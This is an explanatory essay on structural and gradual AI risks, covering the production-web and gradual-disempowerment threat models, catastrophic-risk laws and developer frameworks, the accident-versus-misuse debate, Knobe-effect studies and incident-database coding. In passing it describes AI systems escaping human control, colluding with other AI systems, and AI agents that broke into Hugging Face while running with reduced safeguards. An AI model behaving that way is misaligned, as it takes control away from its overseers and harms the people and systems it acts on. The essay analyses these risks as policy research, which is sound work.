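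Critch and Russell, whose classification has a category for harms with no single maker, tell a story about slowly losing control. They call it the production web and break it into four steps.

**People adopt AI because it helps them.** Managers use software that recommends better decisions, then find that it can do most of their work. Another version of the software can write code and improve the first. Goods become cheaper, and many people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. This step is plausible and has visibly begun. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

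**Companies hand over control to keep up.** Automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies. Suppose an order needs approval from five companies in turn, and each approval takes a day with a human manager but a minute with software. With five human managers, the order takes five days, and automating the first company saves about a fifth of that time. Automating the last cuts the total from a day and four minutes to five minutes, which makes the chain almost 290 times as fast. A company that keeps its human manager therefore faces more pressure to automate as its partners do.

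**People can't agree when to stop.** Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards aren't sure whether the companies still serve people. Critch and Russell compare this with the difficulty of regulating the oil industry, but they also give a hopeful example from food regulation. Small amounts of lead in food harm people too slowly for any one customer to notice, yet regulators succeeded in limiting the lead.

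Firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need, so the companies no longer need people. Their software learned from human executives to pursue a mixture of profit, size and market share. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen without intending to harm anyone, much as an algal bloom can poison swimmers. By then people depend on the companies for food and other necessities, so shutting them down might cause a famine.

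The last step is the least convincing, because it isn't obvious why companies would keep expanding once human customers no longer mattered, or why their owners and governments would let them take the land. The story is also partly about misalignment, since it depends on software with goals that nobody fully understands. In it, nobody can correct those goals in time because of how the companies interact.

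### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues from fewer assumptions that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to take account of what people want, even if no laws change.

Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly force it to negotiate. If automation reduces that share to $10 and companies running on AI provide the rest, the government can ignore a strike but not the companies. People can still vote, but the companies can pay for campaigns, and AI systems may write much of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another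 in this way, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and a loss of trust, until society is too fragile to survive a shock it could once have withstood.

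The shock might be deliberate. A hacker who cuts off a city's electricity intends the blackout, but he may not intend the collapse that follows if the country can no longer recover from a blackout. The shock could also be an international crisis, which connects the gradual route with the first. Leaders who can't trust their intelligence reports, and whose citizens believe nothing they say, have fewer ways to calm a rival.

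### Would anyone stop it?

A serious problem for the production web scenario is that it is hard to see why every owner would give up control. Shareholders want dividends, and would notice and replace a board that let its software pursue size for its own sake. But an owner who slows down alone may lose the business to a competitor. If the owners do keep control, a few very rich people might end up running everything, in which case most people would have lost control even though humanity as a whole had not.

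Voters and regulators might also act, as they did over lead in food. International agreements have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although the damage was gradual and came from many companies. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that these successes happened while governments still depended heavily on their citizens. As the problem gets worse, the people who might correct it lose power. This makes early action especially valuable, but it doesn't show that people will fail to act early.

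One objection is that well-aligned AI would warn us, but a warning helps only if the problem is ignorance. The skippers in the overfished sea all know that the stock is collapsing, and they keep fishing. An AI adviser that cared about its user's interests could explain where automation was heading long before most people worked it out. It might tell a company director that universal automation would be a disaster, then add, correctly, that she will go bankrupt if she alone holds back.

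AI could also help with coordination, for example by drafting agreements and checking that companies keep to them. This is a reason for optimism if enough companies and governments want an agreement and ask for the help. The objections make the full production web look unlikely unless several safeguards fail together. They are weaker against the possibility of a partial loss of influence, which could do great harm without causing extinction.

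### What the laws on catastrophic risk cover

Several new rules require developers of the most advanced AI models to plan for catastrophes. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it to follow California's law more closely. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act.

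| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as signed | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the harm** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A significant impact on the EU market; no figure |
| **Must it come from a single incident?** | Yes | No | No |
| **What the model does** | Gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction; escapes control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them | Contributes to such weapons; or, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Four named risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), plus any others the developer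 identifies |

Suppose the clinic's outage happens in 1,000 towns, and in each town one person who can't get an appointment is seriously injured. The total would be 20 times California's threshold of 50, but no single incident would injure more than one person. Even if all the outages counted as one incident, they wouldn't qualify, because booking an appointment isn't a crime. The Flash Crash was a single incident that briefly wiped out about $1 trillion, a thousand times the $1 billion threshold, but it wouldn't qualify either, because honest trading isn't one of the listed acts.

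New York's original text has no single-incident limit and extends to reckless and grossly negligent crimes, but it still requires one model to do something that would be criminal for a person. Both definitions avoid one problem with the but-for test, because a developer couldn't escape them simply by showing that other models contributed too. California's law covers a model that "materially contributes" to a harm, and New York's covers one that "materially enables" it.

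Neither route to catastrophe fits these definitions well. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and that exclusion would probably cover a military analyst's use of a language model. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Gradual disempowerment would involve no single incident and would consist mostly of companies and governments lawfully buying useful products.

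The EU code comes closest to covering the gradual route. It asks developers to consider risks to democratic processes and economic security, as well as concentration of power. It also lists colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them among the tendencies that can make a model risky. But each developer assesses its own model. If twenty companies' models each replace a small share of a country's workers, every company could honestly conclude that its model poses an acceptable risk, and nobody would have assessed the combined effect.

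### What developers' own frameworks cover

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under most of them, the company assesses whether a particular model has reached a dangerous level of some capability, and what safeguards it then needs.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment might meet the last condition, since it could be irreversible. But it would be hard to classify as measurable, because no test of a single model can show how much influence people will have left after thousands of companies have adopted it.

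Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers misuse, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. It concentrates on what a developer can find and fix in its own systems, as does the company's broader safety research, which sets structural risks aside. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was narrower. It defined a catastrophic risk as devastation directly caused by an AI model that would not have happened without it. Several interchangeable models would each fail this but-for test, because the devastation would have happened without any one of them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times.

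A developer can reasonably reply that it can test its own model but not the world economy, so somebody else would have to do that. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government. A statistics office could start with ordinary figures such as the share of national income that goes to wages. For the first route, the equivalent would be for rival militaries to regularly discuss what their AI systems may do in a crisis and which actions each side would treat as an attack.

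## What is lost by calling such harms malicious or accidental?

The new rules on catastrophic AI risk focus mostly on dangerous models and criminal acts, so they can miss harm that builds up from many lawful acts. Having to label smaller incidents malicious or accidental causes a similar problem, because the label largely determines who investigates, what they look for and when they stop.

### Looking for a culprit

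Suppose the independent pharmacist complains in week 10 of the antibiotic shortage, when she receives 5 crates instead of the 10 she needs. The wholesaler suspects one of the chains wants to drive her out of business. The chain hands over its emails, and lawyers spend ten weeks reading them. They find only an instruction to secure 50 crates a week, so they drop the matter. By then the agents' orders have pushed her delivery down to 3.3 crates. If the wholesaler had instead divided the stock in proportion to last year's purchases, she would have been back to 9.1 crates within a week, whatever the chain's managers intended.

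A case that depends on a state of mind can also fail completely. The hotel guests who sued over shared pricing software in Las Vegas lost after giving up their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. Agreement differs from intent to harm, but it plays a similar part in competition law, where there is often no case without it. This is a single lawsuit, so it doesn't show how often such cases fail.

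The evidence is mixed on whether hunting for culprits leaves the harmful interaction unfixed. Sarao's conviction did nothing to change how trading programs react to one another. But the industry was testing circuit breakers more than four years before prosecutors charged him, when regulators had no culprit. If regulators had found Sarao in the first week, there might have been less pressure to change the market's rules. That is a guess, although Aldrich and colleagues had a similar worry about later prosecutions.

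### Looking for a fault

People who call a harm accidental tend to look for a broken part. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes an early form that coders at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used to classify incidents. The field for "causative factors within AI system" lists three types of failure: the system did not do what its designer or operator really wanted, it operated unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs, or nobody could adequately monitor or control it.

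None of these describes the clinic's outage very well. Someone classifying the outage could treat the nine other agents as part of each agent's surroundings. The natural remedy would then be to make that one agent more robust, which would not have prevented the outage.

A company may also benefit from not finding out what its product does. Suppose a developer could pay $5,000 to test whether its booking agents crash small services. There is a 50% chance that they do. If so, repairing the agents would cost $30,000, and leaving them unrepaired would cause $100,000 of damage. The table shows what the developer pays on average.

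| | It tests, and repairs any problem | It doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| It pays only for harm it knew about | $20,000 | $0 |
| It also pays for harm it should have known about | $20,000 | $50,000 |

If a developer can avoid liability by not knowing about a risk, because the damage then counts as an accident, its best option is not to test. Negligence law is meant to prevent this, but outsiders have to show what the developer should have known. Incident classification can also reward ignorance. Hoffmann counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent, so a company that keeps no record of its doubts is more likely to get the milder label. These are reasons to expect companies to avoid testing, but they don't prove that any company has skipped a test because of them.

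### The dispute over "accident"

By the third Monday, everyone at the clinic expects the booking service to crash, and calling it an "accident" begins to sound like an excuse. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, by the AI researcher David Krueger (2023), makes this complaint about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Krueger argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, when the people who built and released the technology should have known better. He also argued that "misuse" suggests someone intended the harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are just selfish enough to be "willing to trade some x-risk for a large personal benefit".

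Several researchers replied that "accident" had no such meaning for them. John Wentworth associated the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had reduced, which he thought was typical of industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the *accident* at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's classification, gave the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose crashes people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. But one commenter noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

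Much of this disagreement was about connotations. To get past it, Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if "accident" simply meant an incident that the people who ran the AI's code had not specifically wanted. Krueger answered that even this broad definition assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code". This objection matters more here, because a different word would not remove it. The clinic has ten programs with ten owners, and asking what "the" owner wanted leaves out what happened between the programs.

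Byrnes largely accepted the point. He imagined a war in which both sides use AGI and the crossfire kills everyone. Each side's AI does what its generals want, and neither side has to be a "bad actor", so he would call the result neither an accident nor misuse. He concluded that accident and misuse were not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI. Krueger said he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options, not to the words themselves.

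### What the split is good for

The best argument for the split is that stopping an attacker takes different tools from repairing a fault. One commenter on Krueger's post compared AI to guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, but they won't stop a school shooting, which calls for laws and security. Krueger thought AI too unlike guns for the comparison to help much. But the analogy fits the clinic reasonably well if we contrast the ten patients with a saboteur who sends ten queries at nine o'clock to crash the service.

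| Remedy | Ten patients' agents | One saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Ask agents to wait a random few minutes | Works if at least five of them do | He ignores the request |
| Put incoming queries in a queue | Works | Works against ten queries, but he could send ten thousand |
| Block the accounts responsible | Keeps out people who need a doctor | Works until he opens new accounts |
| Prosecute | The patients have probably committed no offence | May deter him |

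A saboteur adapts to whatever the clinic does, while the patients would be glad to see the problem solved. Anyone choosing a remedy therefore needs to know which of them the clinic is dealing with.

Byrnes had another reason to keep a distinction of this kind. He found that newcomers who hear about extinction from AI assume somebody must want it, even after he has told them 25 times that he means something else. A word for harm that nobody wanted helps explain to them what he means.

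Intent matters less when people can't carry it out. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, imagined someone who tries to become a dictator using an AI system he can't control. Bensinger would count the resulting disaster as an accident, because the man's plans didn't affect the outcome.

The split between malicious and accidental works well for identifying whether a harm involved an adversary. It causes trouble when people assume that any harm without an adversary must come from a faulty system, and stop looking once they have found neither.

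### Excuses in the third category

Adding a category for structural risk would seem to solve this, though Shah objected that "structural" sounds even more like an excuse than "accident", because it suggests that the structure was at fault and no particular person or organisation was. Krueger called this a good point but still preferred the structural description, because people who hear only about accidents may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that make them careless.

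The Uber crash shows how easily explaining a harm can turn into excusing the people involved. In a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Krueger suggested that the engineers who disabled the emergency brake might have told themselves they had no choice, because their livelihoods were at risk. An investigator who attributes the crash to this pressure makes much the same excuse for them. Understanding the pressure could help prevent another crash, but it doesn't settle who was at fault.

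"Rogue" can have a similar effect. Journalists and senators used the word for the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it describes the agents' behaviour fairly well. It fits OpenAI's part in the incident less well, because the company had chosen to run the agents with reduced safeguards.

Harsher labels don't necessarily solve the problem. When a commenter proposed "recklessness" for harms of this kind, Bensinger predicted that researchers would find no reckless feelings in themselves and decide that the word did not apply to them.

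People who call a harm "structural" often don't distinguish between the claim that no single participant could have prevented it by acting differently and the claim that nobody could have prevented it. At the clinic, no single patient could have prevented the harm, but the manager could have by adding a queue. Anyone who uses the third category should therefore say who had the power to change the arrangement.

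### How people judge intent

All these labels require someone to decide what was intended, and people's answers depend partly on whether they disapprove of the result. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, showed this with 78 people in a Manhattan park, using two versions of a story. In one, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. In the other version, the programme *helps* the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

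Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, a lieutenant orders his squad to take a hill and doesn't care that the order will move the men into the line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. Of the people who read the first version, 77% said that he had intentionally put the men in the line of fire, while 30% of those who read the other version said that he had intentionally taken them out of it.

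In both versions of each story, the man foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it, so in the narrow sense of intent he intends neither the harm nor the help. The chairman who harms the environment is on the second rung of the fault ladder, knowledge, but most people moved him up to the first.

Knobe also asked people to rate how much blame or praise each man deserved, from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). The correlation alone doesn't show which judgement came first, since people might blame the chairman *because* they think he acted intentionally. But his attitude is the same in both stories, so something about the badness of the result must be affecting the answers.

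The finding has held up well. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two successful replications from 2018, one with a somewhat larger effect than the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports results from the largest random sample discussed here, 2,295 people in Germany who were given the chairman's story. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% called it intentional, while only 7.5% of those who read about the help said the same. The size of the difference varied with gender, migration background and whether the person was a manager.

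However, Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, found no such effect among 416 Iranian students, who each read one of 16 stories. Each story had only 26 readers, but an effect as large as Knobe's should still have been visible. The new stories, the language, or the students' views about responsibility may explain the different result.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect. As Schmidt-Petri and colleagues explain, Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Others think that people infer more about the chairman's attitude than the story tells them, or that blaming him leads them to make a mistake. Another possibility is that people say "intentionally" because "unintentionally" would seem to excuse him.

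Whichever of these explanations is right, someone classifying incidents faces much the same difficulty. Suppose a pharmacy chain's manager learns that his agent's orders are leaving the independent pharmacist short and writes, "I don't care about her, I just want full shelves." Knobe's results suggest that most people would call her shortage intentional. If the manager had never heard of her, they probably wouldn't. The agent, the orders, the deliveries and the repair are the same in both cases.

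### What incident databases record

An event can count as an AI incident even if no one intended harm. In May 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. The fuller wording, reproduced by the British trade association techUK, refers to "one or more AI systems", so it can cover harm from several at once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also bases its working definition on effects.

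The AI Incident Database includes harm whether it was malicious, negligent or accidental. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to leave their own view of intent out of most descriptions. It treats misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an incident.

Others consider intent when they classify these incidents. CSET's early form calls an incident "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one of the people responsible for it expected, and an "accident" if the harm came from a system acting in an unexpected way. The MIT scheme, which Slattery and colleagues developed for published risks, instead classifies by whether the *outcome* was expected. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows the results of applying this scheme automatically.

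| | CSET's early form | MIT scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who classified the incidents | Two people for each | A language model |
| Number of incidents | 100 | 988 |
| Intentional (or "deliberate or expected") | 4% | 42% |
| Unintentional (or "accident") | 72% | 57% |
| Other or unclear | 24% | 1% |

The definitions can't account for the whole gap, because the incidents also differ. But they can give the same case opposite labels. The outage on the clinic's first bad morning is "deliberate or expected" on CSET's form, because every agent did what its owner expected. It is unintentional in the MIT scheme, because the crash surprised everyone.

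The share coded "other" is also only 1%, compared with 30% when Slattery and colleagues' coder classified the published risks. News reports of real events may contain more information about intent than papers about hypothetical ones, or the language model may have a lower threshold for choosing one of the other two categories.

More recently, the MIT AI Risk Repository has put the share of intentional incidents at about half, and its *AI Incident Tracker* page reports that the share has risen every year since 2021. Much of the rise is probably real, because making deepfake videos has become the most common purpose of the systems involved, and people who make deepfakes for scams intend to deceive.

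Still, the labels may be unreliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement about severity was only "fair" on a standard scale. On the questions about cause, which include intent, every language model tested matched the experts' eventual consensus more often than the experts had first matched each other. The experts must have disagreed about some causes, but ten incidents are too few to estimate how often.

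Language models may also share people's tendency to see bad side effects as intentional. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that raw versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral judged good and bad side effects about equally intentional, but that fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model more useful, strengthened Knobe's effect in all of them. This should matter less in the MIT scheme, which counts foreseen harm as intentional anyway, than if someone asked a model to apply the narrower definition.

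Recording several systems is easier than recording what happened between them. Editors of the AI Incident Database can list any number of developers, deployers and systems for one incident, but Atherton and McGregor warn that two names appearing in the same incident shows only that they share a context. CSET's later form did include a question about whether the AI was interacting with another AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, CSET told coders that this "happens very rarely but is possible", as when two autonomous vehicles crash. CSET stopped coding in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, so it never applied the question to the AI agents of 2026.

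The MIT pilot allowed only one category of harm per incident, although its organisers suggest scoring the relevance of every category in future. The version of the scheme on the AI Incident Database page has no category for multi-agent risks.

Some of these harms never reach a coder. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary service outages, however many people complain, unless they have a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. The clinic's outage might qualify because one man spent a week in hospital with an infected hand. If all ten patients had booked for the following day, the database would not include the outage. This rule sensibly keeps out trivial complaints, but it also removes the early, harmless cases that could have warned the clinic.

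### Separate entries instead of one label

An incident record could replace the single label with four entries for everyone involved: what they intended, whether they foresaw the harm, whether they could have prevented it alone or with others, and what they gained. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, already uses separate entries, classifying 202 incidents by cause, responsible party, source of disclosure and impact. The entry on prevention is the least familiar of the four, but it is probably the most useful for emergent multi-agent harm.

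Here is the record for the first morning on which ten agents from ten developers brought down the clinic's booking service.

| | Each patient | Each developer | The clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did they intend?** | To get an appointment | To sell a useful agent | To fill its appointments |
| **Did they foresee the outage?** | No | Unknown, but engineers know that simultaneous requests can jam a system | Unknown, but a test would have revealed the limit |
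| **Could they have prevented it?** | Not alone; any five could have by staying away | Not alone; any five could have by adding a random delay | Yes, alone, with a queue or staggered release times |
| **What did they gain?** | Nothing | Sales, and the cost of adding a delay | The cost of a test and a queue |

The first row shows that there is no culprit to look for. The third shows where to start the repair, without implying that the clinic wanted the outage or that any agent was faulty. It also answers Shah's objection, because nobody can write only "structural".

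The split between malicious and accidental harm is still one row of the table, the row for intent. If a saboteur had sent one of the ten queries, his entry in that row would change and the police could pursue him, but the clinic's entries would stay the same. Arresting him would not have kept the service running, because the other nine queries would still have been four more than it could take.

The entry for gains shows who may be reluctant to change things, but a gain is poor evidence of intent, as Sarao's profit on the day of the Flash Crash illustrates.

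The main drawback of such a record is the work and judgement it takes. Suppose two coders agree on any one entry 80% of the time, independently of the other entries. They would agree on 80% of incidents if each had a single label, but they would fill in all twelve entries of this table identically for only about 7% (0.8¹²). On average they would disagree about two or three entries. A reader could at least see which ones. If the coders disagreed about the label "accident", the reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about foresight, blame or the meaning of the word.

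Some entries in the table would often be guesses. Outsiders rarely know what a company foresaw, and a coder who is angry about the harm may overestimate how much it foresaw, just as Knobe's participants overestimated intent. Deciding who could have prevented a harm also requires judging which precautions were realistic. A public database would have to mark many entries as alleged or unknown. The full table would be a waste of time for a stolen password or a cracked valve. It seems worth the trouble mainly when several parties contributed and the obvious label doesn't suggest a remedy.

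The record would also need a date, because foresight changes over time. By the third Monday, the "no" and "unknown" in the second row have both become "yes" for the patients and the clinic. As before, the clinic can prevent the outage alone but the patients can't.
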